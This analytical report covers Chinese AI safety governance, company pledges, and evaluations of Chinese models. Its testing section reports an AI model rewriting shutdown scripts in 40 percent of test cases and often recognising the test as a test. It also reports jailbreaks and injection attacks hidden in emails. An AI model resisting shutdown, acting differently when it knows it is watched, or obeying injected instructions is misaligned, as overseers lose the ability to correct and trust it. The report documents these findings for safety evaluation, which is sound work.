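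The authority strand has gained institutions too. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) describes the UN's new panel of 40 experts and the first session of its Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. These bodies may also help with security, because the panel's task is to assess the science independently. But neither tests models, and there is still no public institution to carry out China's proposal for shared testing.

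Yao sees the whole field entering a stage of "equal emphasis on development and security", in which security remains a bottom line while access and capacity-building become more prominent. Here the phrase is a call for more attention to development, much as it was in the 2023 rules on generative AI.

### CnAISDA and foreign safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, but China had no obvious counterpart to send to meetings with them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a group of well-connected Chinese experts created one. A few scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s. Invitations to Bletchley and signatures on international statements made the subject more respectable in China, and the experts then designed an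 organisation that could suit both foreign counterparts and the Party.

The experts launched their organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the State Council adviser Xue Lan. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which reverses the English name's order by putting development before safety.

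CnAISDA is more accurately described as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and it also advises the government. Several members test models themselves, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA would. They think this arrangement let the government avoid choosing one member as the national authority on AI safety, and let China take part in international discussions without imposing new requirements on its developers.

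CnAISDA's official standing became a little clearer in July 2025, when it organised the Shanghai conference's first plenary session devoted to safety. Huo Fupeng of the state planning agency said there that CnAISDA's members had founded it "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support. At the same session, the head of CAICT, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

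There is no good evidence that WAICO has displaced CnAISDA. China has a use for both, because governments join WAICO, while CnAISDA gives Chinese scientists a way to talk to foreign safety institutes. But WAICO has far stronger political backing. Xi has promoted it, and the foreign minister signed its agreement. If WAICO starts work on safety standards, officials may well prefer to do that work in an organisation they helped create, and CnAISDA's experts would then have to gain influence there.

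### The dialogue with the United States

US agreement matters most for frontier models because American companies make the strongest ones. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The second round of the dialogue never took place after Donald Trump returned to office, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

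The two sides had also wanted different things from those talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China's approach as part of a broader effort to stabilise relations, somewhat like earlier dialogues on climate. The American delegation, under the National Security Council and the State Department, treated AI as a specialised risk issue.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Both countries can easily share this aim, since such groups threaten order and growth in each. Bessent also said that the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead, and that it would put American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world".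 The Fudan institute reads this as a contest over norms, and the plan to spread American values is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's articles on sovereignty and equal rights.

On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the Chinese and American leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American government had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

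Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said the first talks took place in September, during a round of trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

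The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout.

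The incident channel is the most practical result, but it needs more than a telephone line. Suppose an agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes into an American hospital's network. The company would first have to tell its own government. An official in Beijing would then have to judge the incident serious enough to report, and an official in Washington would need the authority to act on the warning. Two months after the summit, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there were agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

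Bessent wanted the next talks to go further. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could matter more than the channel, because these tests take place while a developer can still hold a model back.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should be involved in any military decision made with AI. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions neither the military agreement nor the round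 of AI talks due that month. The same week, the American government tightened its chip controls, including limits on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

### Which promises the diplomacy encourages

A Chinese developer can learn from these proposals which promises will please its government. Training engineers in Laos, helping an Indonesian ministry adapt a model, and releasing a model's weights, whatever the risks of release, all contribute to China's plans for poorer countries.

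Shared testing is also attractive because, if China and Brazil recognised each other's safety tests, Alibaba could test a Qwen model once and offer it in both countries. How much this improved safety would depend on the test. A certificate showing that a chatbot gives approved answers about Chinese history would not help a Brazilian regulator worried about cyberattacks, so the two countries would first have to agree on which dangers to test for.

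There is some evidence that diplomacy affects what companies promise. In July 2025, CAICT and the AIIA updated the Chinese companies' pledge to add a commitment to join global dialogues on AI safety, and released the new version at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai.

A promise to withhold a model is harder to fit into this diplomacy, especially if a foreign government or company set the terms. Chinese officials could see such a promise as letting foreigners decide how far China may develop. On 16 November, when a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in AI. A Chinese company that adopted such a group's limits would be at odds with its government.

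China's objection is to who sets the limits, so it does not rule out risk thresholds. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, which two foreign governments had announced but which let each company choose its own thresholds. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication. A developer that adopted it could describe the limits as Chinese, even though Concordia AI acknowledges that the framework resembles foreign ones.

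### Bid for influence or opening for agreement

Chatham House sees the diplomacy mainly as a bid for influence. It argues that China is courting the Global South so that it can set the rules for AI, and that capable, cheap models make its offer attractive. A Chinese official said privately that Beijing wanted to greatly expand WAICO's membership. Singer and colleagues see a similar motive in the government's support for CnAISDA. They think CnAISDA's experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed them to gain a place in international discussions.

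*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the case for taking Chinese statements on AI governance seriously. MIRI is an American group that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The memo collects Chinese statements from 2023 to 2026. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition among countries could lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores.

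Zhang spoke when Chinese models were well behind and WAICO did not exist, so a wish to promote either does not explain the speech well. But the collection is selective. MIRI quotes the Initiative's passages on technology for governance and on a UN institution, and omits those on sovereignty and technological monopolies. A negotiator who relied on the memo might be surprised when China asked for relief from chip controls in the same conversation.

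The two readings are more compatible than they look. A government that wants to lead an international organisation has to offer its members something, and it can reasonably offer help with safety. An agreement made for prestige can still be useful if it requires developers to run tests they would otherwise have skipped. But events since 2023 favour Chatham House's reading on priorities, because development gained a new organisation and training places while the detailed safety proposals had no one to carry them out.

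China's proposals are a weaker guide to what it would accept in a negotiation, because the United States has done little to test them. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As long as Washington refuses such rules, Beijing can ask for them without having to show which limits it would place on its own companies.

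Smaller agreements would provide better evidence. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. China could name the agency that will respond to alerts, or let American specialists see how it tests whether a model can help with biological weapons. Either step would require China to give up some secrecy, unlike general statements about human control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

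## What Chinese companies have promised

The pledge that CAICT and the AIIA presented in Shanghai in July 2025 was a revised version of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic document that 17 Chinese companies signed on 24 December 2024. The AIIA led the work on the first version, and CAICT announced it. In *AI Safety in China #19*, Concordia AI called that version Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety to date.

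### The six commitments

The English text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), contains six promises. In short, the companies undertook to:

1. appoint a leader and a specialist team for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", take suitable precautions with open-source projects, and manage risk from development through to deployment;
2. have red-team specialists test each model before they release or update it, with priority for a large model's general understanding, reasoning and decisions, and for its performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law;
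3. guard training data against poisoning, encrypt operational data, and keep business secrets and users' information private;
4. monitor and protect the hardware and software that their systems run on, attack it themselves at regular intervals to find weaknesses, and prepare for emergencies;
5. tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries, and disclose how they govern safety;
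6. study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including bias and "uncontrollable elements", share the findings, and build AI that helps with pressing social problems.

The promises on data and infrastructure cover ordinary computer security and aren't specific to AI. The fields listed for testing are ones where the companies hope to sell their models. The companies promised nothing about weapons, which is less than TC260 had recommended three months earlier. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" comes closest to loss of control, but it appears under research, so a company could meet that promise by publishing a paper.

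### Who signed

Seven of the eight developers that matter most for frontier safety were among the first signatories: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine) and MiniMax (under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology). Moonshot, the eighth, was not among them.

Some of the other ten signatories were never likely to train a frontier model. Huawei and the payments company Ant Group signed, as did the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, the model developer 01.AI, and SenseTime and Megvii, which are best known for computer vision. So did the business software company Fourth Paradigm, the cybersecurity company 360, and two state-owned telephone operators, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary).

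The revised version of July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and added the promise on international dialogue. DeepSeek did not sign this version. Its absence is hard to interpret, because it may have objected to the text or simply not bothered to sign again. But DeepSeek was by then the best-known Chinese developer, so the pledge carried less weight abroad without it.

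### Comparison with Seoul

Singer found some wording identical to that of the Seoul commitments and thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A leader and a specialist team | Named roles inside the company | Match |
| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before and during training | Similar methods, but the AIIA promise on testing starts later |
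| What to test for | General abilities and performance in fields such as healthcare and finance | Severe risks | Weaker |
| Risk thresholds | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Levels of severe risk that are intolerable without adequate safeguards | Weaker |
| Stopping | No promise | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Missing |
| Transparency | A model's abilities, limits and risks, and the company's safety measures | The same, plus a published account of thresholds and safeguards | Partial match |
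| Security | Data, hardware, software and user privacy | Unreleased model weights, including against theft by insiders | Broader, but without a promise on stolen weights |
| Open source | Appropriate safety measures | No specific promise | Added |
| Research and public benefit | Safety research; AI for social problems | Much the same | Match |

A baseline is normally a minimum standard a product must meet, not a level of danger it must stay below. The word "realistic" also makes it easier for a company to set a baseline it can comfortably meet. A strict company could still choose a baseline that works like a threshold, but it would not have to publish it or decide in advance what to do if a model failed to meet it.

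Companies that signed the Seoul commitments have promised not to release a model if filters can't stop it from helping someone make a pathogen. A company that signed the AIIA commitments could release the same model with those filters and a warning about its risks in the documentation, and still claim to have kept all six promises.

Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its damaging crackdown on technology companies. The variety of signatories is a less convincing explanation, because the Seoul commitments also covered very different companies and dealt with this by letting each one set its own thresholds. A simpler possibility is that in December 2024 most Chinese developers were so far behind the frontier that they thought a promise to stop would not apply to them.

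### Traces of the doctrine

The preamble to the AIIA text echoes the doctrine most clearly. In it, the companies say they are making the commitments to seize a new round of development opportunities, and that they will use "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development". The People's Daily headline about security as an escort for AI uses nearly the same pairing.

The companies favored development more than the doctrine requires. The AIIA preamble presents safety as a means to growth and public trust and, unlike the TC260 framework, does not claim to give development and safety equal weight.

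This wording shows little about where the promises came from. Singer argues that Chinese institutions often restate foreign ideas in Party language because an idea needs Chinese roots to last in Chinese policy. If so, the preamble came from the doctrine and most of the rest came from the Seoul commitments. The doctrine may have had more influence on what the drafters left out. They omitted the promise to stop, which is the part of the Seoul commitments that would most directly limit a company's growth. But commercial interest would have led to the same omission, and several American companies without any such doctrine later weakened their own promises to pause.

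### What a state convener changes

A company that writes its own safety policy can fit it to its models and state who will make each decision. It can also rewrite the policy whenever it likes. The AIIA signatories accepted a common text from an alliance guided by the industry ministry. A company that needs regulators to approve its products may find it awkward to refuse to sign, so its signature is weaker evidence of what its managers believe than a policy it wrote itself.

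A state convener has the advantage of being able to ask signatories what they have done. To compile good practice for the industry, CAICT requested details by 15 March 2025, less than three months after the launch, including how companies had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Both frameworks centre on thresholds, so CAICT's follow-up went further than the pledge.

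The public learns much less from these exercises than CAICT does. CAICT has since worked with the AIIA to recruit companies for its 2026 safety evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT found serious risks in Chinese models in earlier tests but mostly didn't name the models. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means a hospital choosing between two models can't find out which did badly.

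In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of its scope or timing. Experts attributed such secrecy to the Chinese authorities' vigilance about AI's dangers and to companies' fear of damaging market confidence. By contrast, American developers publish risk assessments partly because this helps them raise money, said Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit.

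Compliance with the transparency promise has been weak as a result. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, and only nine of those 31 had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count goes back to 2021, so it includes models released long before any company made the promise, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Compliance with the promise on safety teams is harder to measure, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department.

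### The Chinese signatories of Seoul

MiniMax and 01.AI joined Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three by early 2025. All three also signed the AIIA pledge, and each was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025.

None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments when AI Frontiers checked after the Shanghai conference in July 2025. That November, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, looked for frameworks from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found none. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found none. Of the three companies, only Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, so only its framework was overdue, by well over a year.

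Zhipu seems to have some of the practices that a safety framework would describe. It was the only one of the three to answer the Institute's survey. The reviewers credited it with useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally, but still gave it a D− for safety frameworks. They attributed even that grade largely to Chinese regulation, and called leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance "complete passivity".

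That criticism is partly about how responsibility is divided in China. A Chinese manager could say that the state's job is to judge catastrophic risk and the company's job is to comply. But the state has not yet set any rule on catastrophic risk that a company could comply with, so a company that waits for guidance has no threshold.

### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, the first detailed Chinese framework with thresholds.

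The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not tolerate. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both, a promise to stop that the AIIA text lacks.

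Where a model stands relative to the red line depends on what it enables people to do, who might misuse it (or whether the model itself is the threat), and the setting in which it operates. For example, a model that can correct a beginner's mistakes in growing a virus is dangerous if someone who wants to cause an outbreak can use it freely. The same model may stay below the red line if the developer offers it only to vetted laboratories and monitors how they use it. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control the setting and should judge the model as if the would-be attacker already had a copy.

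The laboratory and Concordia AI also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework and published the results. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the work as a sign that Chinese researchers were using similar methods to study the same risks as British and American researchers.

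The laboratory releases its own models, but it has less to lose than the companies by promising to stop, because no product line or share price depends on its next launch. Researchers also gain credit for publishing a new method, while a company that publishes a threshold gives customers and regulators something to hold against it. Diplomacy probably helped too, since the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is a leading figure in CnAISDA, which needs technical work to show its foreign counterparts.

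State backing may also have made it less risky to write about AI and biological weapons. Officials can treat a state-backed laboratory's work on the subject as research in the national interest, but they may start asking about a company's product if the company writes that the product might help to make such weapons.

### DeepSeek's release policy

The companies' reluctance had eased by the end of 2026. On 3 December DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company had not signed the Seoul commitments or joined the second round of the AIIA pledge, but its policy was more specific than either about when to publish a model's weights.

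程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek assesses four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek defines loss of control as when people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. That definition excludes ordinary malfunctions. For each danger, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

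It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and gives it a separate tier for each danger.

| Tier | Ability in the area concerned | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without external filters, consideration of a staged release, approval by the ethics committee |
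| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, and the analysis must show a recorded safety margin below the red line |

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is better at hacking than any model people can download, but still behind the best closed ones, and unremarkable in biology. The model would be L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology, and the L2 rating alone would send it to the committee. DeepSeek could meanwhile offer it through its own website, because that channel needs a separate approval and lets the company keep its filters in place.

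DeepSeek draws on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework for its red lines. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's analysis covers five kinds of red line and uses the same three elements of ability, threat and setting. A state-backed laboratory's research reached a commercial developer's release policy in less than 18 months without any regulator requiring it. Concordia AI was an obvious channel because DeepSeek had commissioned it to evaluate a model that autumn.

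The tiers have a weakness because they depend on what competitors have released. If another company published a model that gave expert help with pathogens, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 and could be released after a routine assessment. One argument for this is that a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. But if several companies reasoned this way, they could lower their safety standards together. DeepSeek has partly guarded against this by recording each model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to a risk, and by promising not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable.

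Much depends on who makes that finding. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts but does not have to. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek keeps its evaluation teams separate from those that manage releases, relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. Outsiders would therefore learn that a margin existed but be unable to check its size.

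DeepSeek opened the document by reaffirming its commitment to open weights, which it credits with speeding up research and economic innovation. It says it aims to manage the risks of release while preserving the value of openness. This reasoning matches the doctrine's, though DeepSeek doesn't use the doctrine's terms. However, any company whose reputation depends on open models would have reason to write the same thing.

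On 4 December, one day after the document was published, Guancha (观察者网) noticed that it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Users had saved copies, and developers were already asking whether the company meant to give up open source. The removal makes the policy harder to rely on, because a public commitment works only if the company continues to acknowledge it. It doesn't show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy.

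### How much the promises are worth

There is a strong case that the Chinese pledges on severe risks are symbolic. The AIIA text contains no threshold or penalty, the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments missed their deadline, and the most specific company policy disappeared from public view within a day. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubted that companies would strictly keep safety promises they had written themselves once these conflicted with profit.

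No one enforces American companies' promises either. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, signed an agreement at the White House on responsibility for frontier models. It calls for four controls: internal measures to stop models from breaking into other systems, a team to maintain those measures and correct problems, independent outside reviewers, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to watch for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to develop standards. President Trump called the agreement morally binding, but CCTV News reported that it is voluntary and has no penalties.

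A government also convened that pledge, so official sponsorship is not unique to China. The requirement for outside reviewers goes further than anything in the AIIA text. The four layers do not include a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

Companies outside China have also kept their Seoul commitments unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) found that all five American signatories it examined had published a framework. Two said they had put most of theirs into practice, one was still doing so, and it was unclear how much the other two had done. The French developer Mistral, which signed at the summit, still had no full framework in the Institute's 2026 index. Reviewers for that index also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached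 a danger threshold, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

This comparison shows that Chinese companies are not uniquely unreliable, but the pledges still aren't equivalent. Reviewers could tell that the American companies had weakened their commitments only by comparing new texts with old ones, and they can't do that for an AIIA signatory that never published its baseline. A published framework also lets employees, journalists and customers object when the company changes it, which is weak enforcement but better than none.

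American developers have also sometimes accepted delays. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to 刘. No regulator forced either delay. Both companies were near the frontier and had rivals close behind, so these decisions are better evidence of commitment than any signed pledge.

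Unlike a company's own policy, the AIIA pledge could give regulators a basis for binding rules, as the AIIA's earlier pledge did. If filing offices began to ask for the risk criteria that CAICT already recommends, companies would have to write down the baselines they promised in 2024, and regulators could then check the models against them.

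## What Chinese developers do and how their models test

Chinese developers publish so little about safety that most of the evidence about their models comes from tests by others. The consultancy Concordia AI monitors Chinese and foreign models. CAICT and the American government test Chinese models, and the British government has worked with the American government on one of them. CAICT and the two governments have found much the same weakness: models that refuse an openly malicious question will often carry out a harmful task.

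### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, it calculates a Risk Index from a model's ability to do harm and the strength of its safeguards. The index can therefore rise when a model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards are unchanged.

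*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the platform's first results, from 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell, at least for cyberattacks. Newer models are rarely less capable than older ones, so better safeguards probably caused the fall.

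Concordia AI reported on 29 May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That is a far bigger jump than any in the first results. Some of it may be due to new tests, which can change an index even when the models stay the same, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July.

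Chinese rules could help explain why misuse and loss of control diverged. Filing tests whether a chatbot refuses forbidden questions, which Chinese developers have had years of practice training for, but not whether a model will let people switch it off. Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because the platform also covers American developers, who don't have to file. It is also easier to teach a model to refuse a request than to find out what it will do when it works alone for hours.

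Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) looks more closely at a single model, the August version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek did not help design the tests or interpret the results, and had no veto over them. Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor.

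| Area | Result for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the best model tested |
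| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails, and 12 percent with them |

The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight model in all five areas, so the release policy that DeepSeek posted a week later would put it in the lowest tier for every danger. However, the model interfered with its own shutdown in two out of five cases. The policy also covers a model's tendencies, but its tiers depend only on ability.

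Concordia AI noticed that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. This might have led it to behave better than usual, or to play along with the scenario as if it were fiction, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40 percent.

The results on safeguards are easier to interpret. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Guardrails, or protections added around the model, restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. However, people who download the weights can run the model without these guardrails. The testers also used only an API, so they didn't measure the effect of retraining the weights, which would probably weaken the model's refusals further.

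DeepSeek paid for this test and let Concordia AI publish unflattering results, which is better evidence of serious intent than its signature on the AIIA pledge. However, Concordia AI co-wrote the framework that DeepSeek takes its red lines from and sells consulting to AI companies. A second evaluator that did not help write the framework would be a useful check.

### CAICT's tests of coding models and agents

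CAICT's most detailed published results cover 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four GLM models from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Overall, it rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable", the best grade. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, most of the models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

The testers checked whether people without expertise could get a model to write attack code. 32.7 percent of attempts succeeded, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when the testers used advanced prompt attacks, and they resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

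These refusal rates are far below the 95 percent that a chatbot needs for filing, even though all three companies are experienced with filing. The comparison is rough, because companies write their own filing questions, while CAICT was trying to defeat the models. But the gap suggests that a good filing result is weak evidence of how a model will behave under attack.

CAICT ran these tests in 2025, and the models have since become much better at hacking. Later that year, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners tested seven frontier models in more realistic network attacks, and none got past standard defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. By summer 2026, Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defenders.

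The coding tests show that CAICT's safety testing covers more than hallucination. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, had first concluded that CAICT had narrowed its testing to hallucination, but he later acknowledged that he had missed the coding tests. In another test that ChinAI describes, CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers and found sensitive material in 6 percent of cases. They called this a new type of content security risk. State testers were checking a model's reasoning, as safety researchers recommend, but they were looking for forbidden content, not signs of deception.

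In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China called the update the most comprehensive overhaul so far, but found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. They rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

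That result makes sense if developers train their models for the tests they have to pass. Chinese regulators have checked chatbot output for three years, and the agents have learned to avoid forbidden content. No rule yet requires a comparable test of what an agent does with a password or a command line.

CAICT's tests put limited pressure on companies to fix this. Registration for the 2026 round is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. CAICT planned to test models in June and July and then issue certificates, which developers that do well can show to customers. Because CAICT usually withholds the models' names, even a developer whose model is rated high-risk may not lose business. Work on loss of control may also go more slowly because CAICT ranked it a medium-to-low priority in its 2025 report.

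### Tests by the American and British governments

Foreign governments name the models they test. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI downloaded the model, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June, and ran it on its own servers. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how testers presented a request. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious questions, such as how to evade common defences, and the model refused most of them. Publicly available tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that required building a working attack on a flaw in Chrome, it never refused, through as many as 300 exchanges. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much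 more often than American ones.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 clearly did well at resisting agent hijacking. CAISI tried 31 published methods, such as hiding an instruction in an email or calendar entry, and none worked. When CAISI's own software searched for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A business that wants an agent to read its mail would pay for this protection, which may be why the model does better here than at refusing to build attacks.

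The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 included a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in Chrome's software, K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did so for about 20 of the flaws, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

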